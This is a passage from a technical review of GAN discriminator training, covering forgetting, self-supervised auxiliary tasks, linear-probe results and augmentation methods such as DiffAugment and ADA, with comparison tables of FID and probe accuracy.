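The declining curve has the same problem, because it also averages three runs. If all three discriminators had been equally good at 500,000 steps, two collapses would cut the average by about two-thirds even if the third discriminator forgot nothing. The decline also began when FID worsened. Chen and colleagues correctly say that the forgetting correlates with unstable training, but the correlation doesn't show which caused the other. Mangalam and Garg's experiment with a small GAN left the same question open.

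Probes 100,000 steps apart are too infrequent to establish the order of events. More frequent measurements are feasible. *Progressive Monitoring of Generative Model Training Evolution* (2024) extracted discriminator features every 5,000 iterations from a GAN that changes people's hair colour, although it did so to monitor the GAN's performance and biases, not to measure forgetting.

The collapsed discriminators also did worse than forgetting alone would explain. Even random weights preserve a good deal of information about an image. In *Structural Adversarial Objectives for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Zhang and Maire, 2023), a linear classifier on an untrained network reached 42.9% on CIFAR-10, over four times the accuracy of guessing. A discriminator that had replaced its class features with others should therefore still beat guessing. An accuracy near 0.1% suggests that the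 later layers had stopped passing on nearly all usable information, which looks more like a numerical breakdown than forgetting.

### What the comparison models add

The network in the "rotation task only" column has the same architecture as SS-GAN's discriminator but trains without a generator. Its task never changes, yet probe accuracy in its later blocks also declined with more training. Presumably these blocks specialised in rotation, as the last block of Gidaris and colleagues' network seems to have done. So a declining probe curve doesn't prove that a changing task has overwritten what the network had learned.

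SS-GAN did much better than either of its two tasks alone. In the last block, it scored 38.3%, compared with 19.5% for rotation prediction and about 22% for the surviving plain GAN. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two losses complement each other. This seems right, and it means that SS-GAN's discriminator doesn't just keep features that rotation prediction would have produced alone. However, they probed the self-modulated variant of SS-GAN, and the plain GAN lacked this change to the generator, which may have affected what the discriminator learned.

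The label-conditioned GAN trained with the same classes that the probe predicts, but SS-GAN overtook it after 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues found that the label-conditioned discriminator's probe accuracy was much higher on its own training images than on held-out ones, a sign of overfitting. A low score may therefore come from memorising the training set or from forgetting.

SS-GAN's features were good for the time. Their 38.3% accuracy was close to the 38.7% published for a network designed for rotation prediction, and well above the 31.0% for BiGAN, which learns features with an extra encoder network.

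### CIFAR-10: smaller differences in working GANs

On CIFAR-10, where the plain GAN trained properly, there was much less lost accuracy to recover. Probe accuracy at the best block was 77.8% for the plain GAN, 78.0% for the label-conditioned GAN, 76.2% for rotation prediction alone and 79.9% for SS-GAN, with standard deviations below one point. The plain GAN's last block reached 77.6%, almost the same as its best block.

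The label-conditioned GAN's FID was about four points lower than the plain GAN's, even though its discriminator's features were no better. An FID gain of that size can therefore occur with almost no change in probe accuracy. This fits poorly with the idea that better features explain better images, but doesn't refute it, because class labels can help a generator in other ways.

Hou and colleagues provide better evidence of forgetting in a GAN that works, using nearly the same protocol on BigGAN without class labels. During training on CIFAR-10, the plain GAN's probe accuracy rose and then fell, while SSGAN-LA's kept rising. Collapse probably doesn't explain the fall, since the plain GAN reached an FID of 10.83. Accuracy also rose and then fell for the model with a separate real-or-generated head for each rotation. That model trains on rotated images but never has to predict the angle, so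 the contrast with SSGAN-LA suggests that predicting the angle helps to maintain class information.

The table lists their probe accuracies alongside the FIDs of the same models. The CIFAR-10 discriminator has four blocks and the Tiny-ImageNet one has five.

| Model | CIFAR-10, last block | CIFAR-10 FID | Tiny-ImageNet, block 4 | Tiny-ImageNet, last block | Tiny-ImageNet FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
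| Plain GAN | 76.9% | 10.83 | 32.5% | 14.1% | 31.01 |
| Rotation as augmentation only | 77.2% | 10.01 | 26.3% | 11.0% | 52.54 |
| Separate heads per rotation | 76.8% | 7.80 | 27.9% | 22.4% | 39.57 |
| SS-GAN | 78.4% | 7.52 | 34.6% | 31.3% | 30.09 |
| SSGAN-MS | 78.7% | 7.08 | 34.4% | 34.1% | 25.76 |
| SSGAN-LA | 80.3% | 5.87 | 34.9% | 35.1% | 23.69 |

On CIFAR-10, the separate-heads model had the lowest probe accuracy in the table, and its accuracy declined during training. By this measure its discriminator was forgetting, but its FID was only 0.28 worse than SS-GAN's. The forgetting may have been real but too mild to affect image quality much.

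The differences in the last block were similar on CIFAR-100, where the plain GAN scored 50.4%, SS-GAN 51.3% and SSGAN-LA 54.3%. The separate-heads model was again the worst, at 49.2%.

### Where the information is lost on Tiny-ImageNet

The most striking difference among working GANs is in the last block on Tiny-ImageNet, where the plain GAN scored 14.1% and SS-GAN 31.3%. One block earlier, the plain GAN scored 32.5%, only 2.1 points behind SS-GAN. Its discriminator had the class information but discarded much of it in the last block, where the network has to reduce the whole image to a single classification as real or generated. These figures come from one point in training, so they don't show whether the last block held more class information earlier and then forgot it.

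SS-GAN's last block was more than twice as accurate as the plain GAN's, but its images were barely better, with an FID less than one point lower. The separate-heads model's last block was also more accurate than the plain GAN's, but its FID was much worse.

Probe accuracy at block 4 tracks image quality far better. It ranks the six models in almost the same order as FID, with only SS-GAN and SSGAN-MS swapped, and their accuracies differ by just 0.2 points. Perhaps the generator benefits from what the discriminator can extract anywhere in the network, not from what remains at the end. Six models on one dataset can't establish that, and the better generator could instead be the cause of the higher accuracy, because the discriminator then has to detect subtler differences.

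### Features and images can come apart

Tran and colleagues probed the last convolutional layer of Dist-GAN's discriminator on CIFAR-10 at different weights on rotation prediction. Probe accuracy was similar for most weights of 1 or more, and only slightly lower at a weight of 7, which made the generator collapse. But in Chen and colleagues' ImageNet runs, collapse left the plain GAN's features useless. This difference would make sense if rotation prediction, which trains only on real images, can maintain the features even when the generator collapses.

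Chen and colleagues looked for a more general relationship by plotting accuracy against FID for 30 checkpoints of each model, ten from each of three runs, leaving out models with an FID above 100. On CIFAR-10, higher accuracy was associated with lower FID for every model, although accuracy varied by up to four points among checkpoints with the same FID. On ImageNet, they found such a relationship only for SS-GAN, and only in the last two blocks. The CIFAR-10 correlation is weak evidence that features and images affect each other, because both tend to improve during training and would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

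### StyleGAN and transformer discriminators

Newer discriminators have had their features measured mostly at the end of training. Zhang and Maire trained a linear support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, on the features of several CIFAR-10 discriminators:

| Model | Linear accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 69.3% | 17.50 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 76.5% | 3.60 |
| Standard hinge loss | 77.2% | 18.54 |
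| New objectives, spectral normalisation | 83.9% | 26.41 |
| New objectives, new smoothness penalty | 89.8% | 13.63 |

Zhang and Maire's new objectives have the discriminator output a vector instead of a single score, compare the mean and spread of these vectors for real and generated images, and group similar images together. StyleGAN2-ADA made by far the best images, but its features were slightly worse than those of an ordinary GAN whose FID was five times as high. This is a loose comparison because StyleGAN2-ADA's networks are larger and differ in many other ways. The models in the last three rows share an architecture, and among these, the one with spectral normalisation also had better features but worse images than the standard GAN.

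StyleGAN2-ADA's features also did not group images mainly by class, although a linear classifier reached 76.5% accuracy on them. When Zhang and Maire sorted the features into ten clusters without using labels, the clusters matched the classes for only 29% of images, compared with 80% for their own model. The linear classifier had to pick out class differences among stronger differences between images.

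*Training GANs with Stronger Augmentations via Contrastive Discriminator* (2021) used probes to test whether generated images help or harm a discriminator's features. Its discriminators learn to match two altered copies of the same photograph. With StyleGAN2's discriminator architecture, adding generated images to this training raised linear-probe accuracy from 86.2% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.1% to 68.1% on CIFAR-100. Two other architectures also improved on both datasets, so exposure to a changing generator does not necessarily erode class features. However, this is weak evidence about ordinary GANs, because in this method the usual real-or-generated loss trains only a small output network and cannot alter the features beneath it.

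Probe curves over the course of training seem to be lacking for StyleGAN-type and transformer discriminators, and they would need careful interpretation. *Dynamically Masked Discriminator for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) reports that StyleGAN2's discriminator learns more slowly as training goes on, so a flat curve might mean that it had stopped learning, not that it was retaining features well. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, train their transformer discriminator to match the features of DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, on real images. This constant external signal would mask any tendency to forget those features.

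### Class accuracy is an indirect measure

All these probes predict object classes, but the theory of forgetting concerns structure, texture and other properties that a generator can get wrong. A discriminator could distinguish dogs from lorries perfectly and have no feature for the number of legs on a dog. It could also encode class information but still use a faint pixel pattern to classify images as real or fake, so probes cannot confirm or rule out the shortcuts examined in the frequency tests.

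Work on diffusion models gives another reason for doubt. Some of these models train faster when they also learn to match the features of a pretrained vision network. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) compares such networks and finds that their linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicts the quality of the generated images, with absolute correlations below 0.31. How well their features preserve an image's spatial structure predicts quality much better, with correlations above 0.82. A GAN discriminator guides its generator through gradients instead, but it also has to indicate where an image is flawed, and a class label doesn't contain that information.

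Researchers could probe for texture directly. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trains linear classifiers on early, middle and late layers of several vision models to recognise categories of texture. The same method would work on a discriminator at intervals during GAN training. It might miss relationships between sets of textures, which the linear classifiers in that work failed to capture but a nonlinear measure detected.

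## Results from other self-supervised tasks

Rotation prediction trains a discriminator to find cues to an image's orientation, which may not help it detect blurred textures or repetitive outputs. Researchers have therefore tried tasks that require it to learn how the parts of an image fit together, what distinguishes one image from another, or enough detail to reconstruct an image. Most of these tasks lowered FID, and some of the largest gains came with very few training images. Only a few experiments examined what information the discriminator had retained, and none directly measured shortcuts in a GAN.

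### Putting the parts of an image in order

*DeshuffleGAN* (Baykal and Unal, 2020) trains the discriminator to solve jigsaw puzzles. It cuts each image into nine tiles and shuffles them into one of 30 orders, selected from the 362,880 possible orders by how many positions they differ in. The discriminator predicts which of the 30 was used. As in SS-GAN, it learns the task only from real images, and the generator is rewarded when the discriminator correctly identifies the order of shuffled generated images. If a generated cat has an eye below its mouth, its tiles do not fit the usual pattern and the generator's loss should rise.

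The task was added to three relativistic GANs with different loss functions. In a relativistic GAN, the discriminator judges whether an image, real or generated, is more realistic than the average image of the other kind. The data were 126,227 photographs of churches and 5,652 of cat faces.

| FID | Churches | With deshuffling | Cat faces | With deshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 29.02 | 28.41 | 21.05 | 21.91 |
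| Least-squares loss | 21.05 | 20.23 | 15.85 | 15.10 |
| Hinge loss | 24.77 | 23.55 | 22.07 | 21.18 |

Baykal and Unal measured only image quality, and the five improvements are between 2% and 5%. They used one random seed throughout and took two of the cat baselines from an earlier paper, so differences this small may be noise. The gaps were much larger when they picked the checkpoint with the lowest generator loss instead of the best FID. With the hinge loss on churches, for example, the FID was 41.55 without the task and 24.43 with it. The task may have made training steadier, but only the model trained with it includes the deshuffling term in its generator loss, so picking the lowest loss may select quite different checkpoints for the two models.

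The generator's reward has the same bias as SS-GAN's because the classifier never trains on generated images. Hou and colleagues note that their theory covers shuffled patches as well as rotations. An image whose tiles are interchangeable, such as a clear sky, gives the generator a loss of $\log 30\approx3.40$ before weighting, compared with 1.39 for an image with no detectable rotation. Baykal and Unal kept SS-GAN's weight of 0.2, so the weighted penalty can reach 0.68, compared with 0.28 for rotation.

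In *FX-GAN*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020) also tried to make the discriminator learn structure. They swapped random pairs of patches in a real image's feature map (the grid of activations from a convolutional layer) and trained the discriminator to detect whether a swap had occurred. Swapping changes the arrangement of the patches but not the texture inside them, so a discriminator that checks only texture should fail at this task. They report better quality, variety and stability than strong baselines, both with and without class labels. Their analysis of the task tracks how often the discriminator misjudges a swap, which shows whether it has learned the task but not whether it has forgotten anything else.

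### Telling images apart

Contrastive learning treats every image as a class of its own. In the usual version, a program makes two altered copies of an image, for example with different crops and colours, and a network turns each copy into a vector of length 1. The network then has to pick out a copy's partner from a set that also contains copies of other images. If $v$ is the vector for one copy, $v_0$ the vector for its partner and $v_1,\dots,v_N$ the vectors for the others, the loss is

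$$-\log\frac{\exp(v\cdot v_0/\tau)}{\sum_{j=0}^{N}\exp(v\cdot v_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose $\tau=0.1$, the partner's similarity is 0.9 and the similarity of each of 99 other copies is 0.1. The partner then gets a probability of 0.97, and the loss is 0.03. If the network gave all 100 copies the same vector, the loss would be $\log100\approx4.6$. Training therefore favours features that differ between images but survive the alterations.

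#### InfoMax-GAN

*InfoMax-GAN* (Lee, Tran and Cheung, 2020) matches parts of an image with the whole instead of matching altered copies. One layer of the discriminator gives an $M\times M$ grid of local vectors, and the next gives a single vector for the whole image. For each whole-image vector, the discriminator has to pick out the local vectors that come from the same image from all those in the batch. It trains on this task with real images, and the generator gets a reward when the discriminator can do the matching on generated ones.

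Unlike the rotation reward, this one penalises repetition. In a batch of $N$ different images, the $M^2$ local vectors from the right image share the probability, so the lowest possible loss is $\log M^2$. If all $N$ images are identical, $NM^2$ vectors share it and the lowest loss is $\log NM^2$. Complete collapse therefore raises the minimum by $\log N$, or about 4.2 in a batch of 64. Lee and colleagues also tested partial collapse, using CIFAR-10 test images in place of a generator's output. Matching was most accurate with all ten classes, less accurate with any single class, and almost always wrong with one repeated image. In a similar test of rotation prediction by Tran and colleagues, images of horses alone had given a lower loss than the full set.

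Lee and colleagues trained all their models with the same code and settings:

| FID | SNGAN | SS-GAN | InfoMax-GAN | Both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.74 | 62.48 | 58.91 | 56.45 |
| CelebA | 14.04 | 16.39 | 10.63 | 11.93 |
| STL-10 | 40.48 | 38.97 | 37.49 | 37.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.76 | 24.64 | 21.22 | 21.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.63 | 16.59 | 17.14 | 15.42 |

InfoMax-GAN beat SS-GAN on every dataset except CIFAR-10. Adding the contrastive task to SS-GAN always helped, so Lee and colleagues call the two improvements orthogonal. But adding rotation prediction to InfoMax-GAN helped only on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and it made the generated faces worse. The result on faces is less certain, because the unmodified InfoMax-GAN did much worse than SNGAN on CelebA in Li, Xia and colleagues' filtering experiments.

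As with rotation prediction, the gains were much larger where the baseline had failed. FID on CIFAR-10 fell from 164.74 to 24.42 with one discriminator step per generator step, but only from 18.63 to 17.14 with five.

Lee and colleagues tested for forgetting by repeating Chen and colleagues' experiment with a classifier whose target class changes every 1,000 steps. When they added the contrastive task, accuracy stayed high after each switch, and they concluded that the classifier remembered all the earlier classes. But as in the original experiment, high accuracy mainly shows that the classifier adapted quickly to each new target. They did not test the discriminator of an actual GAN for forgetting.

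#### ContraD

Jeong and Shin go further in *Training GANs with Stronger Augmentations via Contrastive Discriminator*, which introduces ContraD. In an ordinary GAN with an auxiliary task, the real-or-generated loss and the auxiliary loss both shape the discriminator's main features. ContraD trains the main network only with contrastive losses:

1. On real images, it uses the standard task of matching two altered copies.
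2. On generated images, it uses a variant that treats all of them as partners, which draws their vectors together and pushes them away from those of real images.
3. A small two-layer network takes the resulting features and gives the usual real-or-generated score. When the discriminator trains, the gradient of this score's loss stops before it reaches the main network.

The generator still receives gradients through both networks. The difference between real and generated images still shapes the main features, since the second loss depends on it, but the design changes how it does so.

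Jeong and Shin removed parts of the method on CIFAR-10, using either a small convolutional discriminator or a larger ResNet-18:

| FID | Small discriminator | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| Real-or-generated loss also trains the main network | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| No contrastive loss on real images | 11.9 | 182 |
| No contrastive loss on generated images | 210 | 232 |

Stopping the gradient made little difference with the small discriminator but a large one with ResNet-18. A larger network may overfit or pick up a narrow cue more easily, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

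The small discriminator's third row is the most surprising. Without the self-supervised task on real images, the method still gave nearly all its improvement over an ordinary GAN with the same architecture, which scored 26.6. Most of the gain must have come from the strong alterations, the contrastive way of separating real from generated images, or both. The alterations weren't enough by themselves. A competing method that penalises changes in the discriminator's score when an image is altered got worse with the same alterations, going from 14.0 to 20.6.

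ContraD also lowered FID on the CelebA-HQ face dataset, from 24.8 to 17.1 on average over three runs. With StyleGAN2 on CIFAR-10, the reduction was smaller, from 11.1 to 9.80, and DiffAugment had already reached 9.89 without an auxiliary task. Jeong and Shin's linear probes did not include an ordinary GAN or track the features during training, so they provide little evidence about forgetting.

#### InsGen

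InsGen, introduced in Yang and colleagues' *Data-Efficient Instance Generation from Instance Discrimination*, adds contrastive tasks to StyleGAN2-ADA. The discriminator learns to tell real images from each other and generated images from each other, with a separate output network for each task. Each generated image is paired with another made from an almost identical noise vector, so the discriminator has to ignore slight changes in content as well as in crop and colour. The generator is also trained to produce images that the discriminator can tell apart.

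On face photographs, FID fell from 7.29 to 4.90 with 10,000 training images and from 3.88 to 3.31 with the full dataset of 70,000. On animal pictures, with about 5,000 of each kind, it fell from 3.55 to 2.60 for cats, from 7.40 to 5.44 for dogs and from 3.05 to 1.77 for wild animals.

Yang and colleagues then added the parts of their method one at a time, training on 2,000 faces. Training the discriminator to tell real images apart lowered FID from 15.60 to 14.15. Training it to tell generated images apart as well lowered FID to 13.46, and making each generated image's partner from a near-identical noise vector lowered it to 12.19. Rewarding the generator lowered it to 11.92. More than half of the improvement came from the two steps that involved training the discriminator on generated images, whose distribution keeps changing. This fits poorly with the idea that an auxiliary task helps because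 its data stay the same. With so few photographs, extra images may have mattered more than a stationary task.

The InsGen paper also plots the discriminator's scores during training. InsGen's discriminator scored real images higher and generated images lower than ADA's did, which the paper interprets as greater discriminative ability. But a discriminator would also separate the two groups this way if it had memorised the 2,000 photographs or found a reliable shortcut. InsGen's better FID is evidence against serious memorisation, but it does not show which cues the discriminator used.

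### Reconstructing the image

A discriminator can solve a classification task using only part of an image, but to reconstruct the whole image it needs information from every region. *Towards Faster and Stabilized GAN Training for High-fidelity Few-shot Image Synthesis* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in FastGAN, a small GAN designed to train on few images with one graphics card. FastGAN adds two decoders to the discriminator. One reconstructs a small version of the whole image from a coarse layer, and the other reconstructs a random crop from a finer layer, so the features have to preserve both composition and detailed texture. The decoders and discriminator train on this task with real images only, and the generator's loss does not include it.

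The baseline already had spectral normalisation and DiffAugment. FastGAN's other addition is a set of shortcut connections in the generator. The table shows the effect of each addition with 100 to 389 training images.

| FID | Baseline | With generator connections | With decoders | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 108.19 | 94.21 | 56.25 | 50.66 |
| Cats | 150.3 | 72.97 | 36.74 | 35.11 |
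| Barack Obama | 62.74 | 52.50 | 44.34 | 41.05 |
| Pandas | 15.4 | 14.39 | 10.12 | 10.03 |
| One grumpy cat | 42.13 | 38.17 | 29.38 | 26.65 |

The decoders helped much more than the connections on all five sets. The baseline usually collapsed after 10 hours of training, while the full model still produced good images after 20.

A generator that copied its training images would also get an excellent FID, because these scores compare generated images with the training set. Liu and colleagues checked for copying by finding the closest training image to each generated one. For dogs, the average perceptual distance was 0.56, compared with 0.38 between a real photograph and a flipped and cropped copy of itself. So the generator was not just making slightly altered copies of photographs.

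The FastGAN paper also compared reconstruction with other tasks on 10,000 nature photographs. The baseline's FID was 62.28. Predicting the original proportions of images stretched to a square gave 59.22, a contrastive task gave 57.04, and reconstruction gave 43.65. Adding the other two tasks to reconstruction worsened its score to 47.65. The reconstruction score comes from the complete FastGAN, so the models with other tasks probably had the generator connections too, and part of their small advantage over the baseline may come from those connections.

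#### What the discriminator keeps

Liu and colleagues are among the few to have directly measured how much image information the discriminator keeps. They froze each discriminator after GAN training and trained a new decoder to reconstruct images from its second-to-last layer. If the layer has discarded part of the image, the decoder cannot restore it. The table shows the perceptual distance between the originals and the reconstructions, where a lower distance means the layer kept more of the image.

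| Discriminator | 1,000 faces | 1,000 paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 1.94 | 2.42 |
| GAN training only | 2.42 | 2.68 |
| With contrastive task | 1.82 | 2.12 |
| With reconstruction task | 1.08 | 1.81 |
| With both tasks | 1.35 | 1.93 |

GAN training left the discriminator with less recoverable information about images than it had before training. This fits the theory that a discriminator keeps only what it currently needs to separate real images from generated ones. StyleGAN2's discriminator also ended up with less than it had at random initialization, even when trained on all 70,000 faces, although it kept more than when trained on 1,000.

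This isn't quite forgetting in the sense of losing learned features. Random weights preserve much of an image without having learned anything, and any network that reduces an image to one score has to discard information. Measurements during training would show whether the discriminator gained useful features and then lost them. The test also favours the reconstruction task, since that discriminator had trained on nearly the same problem. The contrastive result is more informative because that task never required the discriminator to reconstruct anything.

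### Predicting how an image has changed

#### AugSelf-GAN

DiffAugment trains the discriminator to recognise a real photograph whatever its brightness or position, which may make it insensitive to both. AugSelf-GAN, the augmentation-aware method of Hou and colleagues, makes the discriminator retain this information. It subtracts the original image's features from the augmented image's features, and a single linear layer predicts the augmentation settings from the difference. A linear layer can do little processing, so the features themselves have to encode the change.

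On Liu and colleagues' five small datasets, AugSelf-GAN lowered the FID of StyleGAN2 with DiffAugment by 18% to 45%. The largest drop was from 46.87 to 26.00 on the 100 Obama photographs, and all five scores were better than FastGAN's. The improvement was smaller with more images. On faces, FID fell from 25.66 to 23.38 with 1,000 photographs and from 5.05 to 4.95 with 30,000.

Hou and colleagues also compared linear probes of the discriminators on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They interpret the results as confirming that insensitivity to augmentation had limited what DiffAugment's discriminator learned. This comparison measures features, but it tests whether the discriminator ignores augmentations, not whether it forgets.

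#### LT-GAN

*LT-GAN*, by Patel, Kumari and colleagues, instead bases its task on changes in the generator's input. It adds a small random vector $\epsilon$ to the noise vector $z$ and records how the discriminator's intermediate features differ between $G(z)$ and $G(z+\epsilon)$. An auxiliary network receives these differences for two starting images and decides whether the same $\epsilon$ caused both. The same $\epsilon$ should change different images in the same way, for example by making each face smile.

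This loss trains the auxiliary network and the generator, but not the discriminator. LT-GAN is therefore useful as a comparison, because its auxiliary task cannot directly stop the discriminator from forgetting. Patel and colleagues tested it against SS-GAN and reported the best of three runs:

| FID | Baseline | LT-GAN | SS-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 35.74 | 31.35 | 33.63 |
| CelebA-HQ | 25.95 | 19.63 | 26.85 |
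| CIFAR-10 | 25.39 | 22.10 | 22.88 |

LT-GAN did at least as well as SS-GAN on all three datasets, so a self-supervised task can improve images about as much as rotation prediction even if it gives the discriminator nothing new to learn. LT-GAN may still affect forgetting indirectly, because its discriminator does train on the altered images as ordinary generated ones, and a more orderly generator may be easier to keep up with. The gains were small for stronger GANs, with scores improving from 11.43 to 11.15 for StyleGAN on CelebA-HQ and from 10.34 to 9.94 for BigGAN on ImageNet.

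### Shortcuts in the tasks themselves

An auxiliary task teaches useful features only if the discriminator cannot solve it more easily without them. DeshuffleGAN's tiles, for instance, have no gaps between them, so a network could order them by matching lines and colours across their edges, without recognising a church or a cat. A generated building with a door in its roof would pass this test if lines and colours continued smoothly from tile to tile. The network may not need all the tiles either. Two tiles can occupy $9\times8=72$ pairs of positions, so locating the two tiles that contain a cat's eyes might be enough to distinguish most of the 30 arrangements.

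FX-GAN's task may also be easier than it sounds. In Huang and colleagues' ImageNet runs, the discriminator's error in detecting swaps fell to zero, and it fell sooner in a network with self-attention, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. They explain that self-attention helps the network notice patches that do not belong together. Abrupt changes at the patch borders would be another clue. Once the discriminator solves the task with high confidence, the task's gradient almost vanishes and provides little protection against forgetting.

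For contrastive tasks, the alterations determine which shortcuts remain. Two lightly altered copies of a photograph have nearly the same colours, so a network can match them by colour alone. When Jeong and Shin replaced their strong alterations with flips and small shifts, linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.5% to 72.9%, and FID rose from 10.9 to 13.7. Liu and colleagues suspect that even with strong alterations, a few local patterns are enough to tell images apart.

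#### Faces and symmetric textures

Rotation prediction can fail because it is too easy or because it is impossible. Let $q$ be the probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct angle. The gradient on that angle's logit has size $1-q$. On aligned faces, the discriminator soon learns to use the eyes to predict the angle. At $q=0.99$ the gradient is only 0.01, so the task does little to train the discriminator on skin, teeth or jaw shape.

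With gravel seen from above, all four angles are equally likely, and no feature can raise $q$ above 0.25 on average. Individual gradients are large, but they point in conflicting directions and cancel. A plain brick wall is between these extremes. The network learns the direction of the bricks but nothing about their surface. It can distinguish horizontal courses from vertical ones but not top from bottom, so the best possible loss is $\log2\approx0.69$.

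An uninformative task would explain why FID doesn't improve on faces, but not why it often gets worse, as Chen and colleagues and Patel and colleagues both found on CelebA-HQ. Liu and colleagues also found that rotation prediction did worse than no auxiliary task on both faces and paintings. Perhaps the task uses capacity the discriminator needs, or the generator's reward biases it towards faces with an obvious orientation. The effect also depends on the amount of data. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, rotation prediction improved StyleGAN2's FID from 78.80 to 66.64 with 2,000 faces but worsened it from 3.66 to 4.16 with the full dataset.

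#### Losing robust features on fixed data

Networks trained to reconstruct images can also learn shortcuts. In *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning*, Fu, Dong and Meng (2025) studied a masked autoencoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. They trained it on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. As training went on, its performance on the original photographs kept improving, but its performance on copies repainted in other styles peaked partway through and then steadily declined. They conclude that the network unlearned robust features in favour of texture.

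This experiment had no generator and used a fixed set of training photographs. If Fu and colleagues are right, a network can lose general features while training on a stationary task, so adding such a task to a discriminator doesn't guarantee that it will keep those features. The decline could also mean that texture came to dominate the features while they still contained information about shape.

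Repainting the training images, the obvious remedy, introduced another shortcut. When Fu and colleagues trained the network to reconstruct repainted images in the same style, it learned to copy the new textures without learning more about the content. They got better results by varying the style while keeping the content constant, and by giving the decoder the style separately. FastGAN's decoders don't receive the style separately, so its discriminator could remove much of the reconstruction loss by recording colour and texture.

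## Remedies without an auxiliary task, and what current GANs use

Some of the largest gains from auxiliary tasks came with small training sets, where the discriminator memorises its training images. This problem is easy to confuse with forgetting. Since 2020, researchers have reduced memorisation, supplied the discriminator with general features and stabilised its training, all without auxiliary tasks. On datasets where both kinds of method have been tested, these remedies often match or outperform self-supervised tasks.

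### Augmenting the discriminator's images

In *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020), Zhao, Liu and colleagues trained BigGAN on 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10. The discriminator soon classified nearly all its training images correctly, but its accuracy on validation images fell below 30%. Presumably it was classifying most unfamiliar photographs as generated. Such a discriminator penalises any image that isn't a copy of a training photograph, so its gradient gives the generator little information about photographs in general.

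The usual remedy for memorisation in image classifiers is to alter the training images at random. This is harder to do in a GAN. Zhao and colleagues tried it on all of CIFAR-10, using shifts, colour changes and blanked-out squares:

| Images altered | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 9.59 |
| Real images only | 49.38 |
| Real and generated images, in discriminator updates only | 126.96 |
| Real and generated images, in both networks' updates | 8.59 |

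When they altered only the real images, the generator learned to produce blank squares and odd colours. When they altered both real and generated images, but only during the discriminator's updates, the discriminator classified over 90% of altered images correctly but under 10% of the unaltered generated images, which were the ones the generator got its gradients from. Li, Xia and colleagues' filtering experiments failed in much the same way when the two networks trained on differently filtered images. The last row is DiffAugment, which also alters generated images during the generator's updates. The gradient passes back through the alterations, so they must be differentiable.

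ADA, which Karras and colleagues developed at the same time, also alters images in both networks' updates. It estimates overfitting from the discriminator's logits on real training images:

$$r_t=\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{sign}(D_{\text{train}})]$$

$r_t$ is 1 if every training image gets a positive logit and 0 if half of them do. Every four batches, ADA raises the probability of applying each alteration if $r_t$ is above 0.6 and lowers it if $r_t$ is below. At this target, the discriminator classifies 80% of the training images as real.

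As with rotations, leaving some images unaltered can prevent leaks even when the alteration is drastic. If it turned 90% of real and generated images black, one could still compare the two distributions using the other 10%. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) traces this idea to earlier work on corrupted images, which found that a generator can learn the original distribution if the distribution of corrupted images uniquely determines the original one.

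Augmentation helps much more when data is scarce. With StyleGAN2, DiffAugment lowered FID from 11.07 to 9.89 on all of CIFAR-10 and from 36.02 to 14.50 on a tenth of it. With a label-conditioned BigGAN on ImageNet, it lowered FID from 7.62 to 6.80 on the full dataset and from 25.37 to 13.28 on a quarter of it. Karras and colleagues found that most of the benefit on 2,000 faces came from flips, rotations, shifts and other geometric changes. On the full set of 70,000 faces and their mirror images, every type of augmentation made FID worse.

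### Overfitting and forgetting

Overfitting, in which the discriminator learns too much about particular photographs, is different from forgetting, in which it loses something it had learned. Researchers can detect overfitting by testing the discriminator on held-out real images, and forgetting by testing it on old generated images or running repeated linear probes. Overfitting should shrink as the number of photographs grows, but according to Chen and colleagues, forgetting comes from the changing generator and could happen even with unlimited photographs.

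The remedies differ too. In Thanh-Tung and Tran's small experiments, gradient penalties reduced forgetting of old samples. But when Zhao and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on a tenth of CIFAR-10, the best FID they got from a wide range of penalty strengths was 26.87, compared with 14.50 with DiffAugment.

Memorisation can still act as a shortcut. A memorised photograph is easy to recognise as real, so gradient starvation could keep the discriminator from learning more general features. Karras and colleagues observed that, without augmentation, the gradients reaching the generator became very simplistic over time. They explain that the discriminator had come to rely on "only a handful of features", which left the generator free to make images that were otherwise nonsense. With ADA, the gradients stayed detailed. They show only example gradients and did not test which features the discriminator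 used. But their description is close to the definition of a shortcut, and augmentation might help partly because it hides each cue some of the time.

*Data-Efficient Instance Generation from Instance Discrimination* lists scores for several remedies on the same faces:

| FID | 2,000 faces | 10,000 faces | All faces and mirror images |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 78.80 | 30.73 | 3.66 |
| With rotation prediction | 66.64 | 25.37 | 4.16 |
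| With DiffAugment | 24.32 | 7.86 | – |
| With ADA | 15.60 | 7.29 | 3.88 |
| With ADA and InsGen's contrastive tasks | 11.92 | 4.90 | 3.31 |

(The ADA runs on the smaller sets also used mirror images, which helped slightly.)

Rotation prediction helped on the two smaller sets and hurt results on the full one. ADA's results follow the same pattern, with much larger gains. This suggests that rotation prediction helped by making memorisation a little harder. If it also prevented forgetting, that had no visible benefit when there were plenty of photographs.

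This is an imperfect test of rotation prediction. Aligned faces are poorly suited to the task, and the rotation scores seem to come from Karras and colleagues' experiments, which used weights of $\alpha=10$ and $\beta=5$ instead of SS-GAN's 0.2 and 1. They checked that the discriminator had learned the task, but 10 is a very large weight for a biased reward. In the earlier example of horses and plates, that weight would eliminate nearly all the plates.

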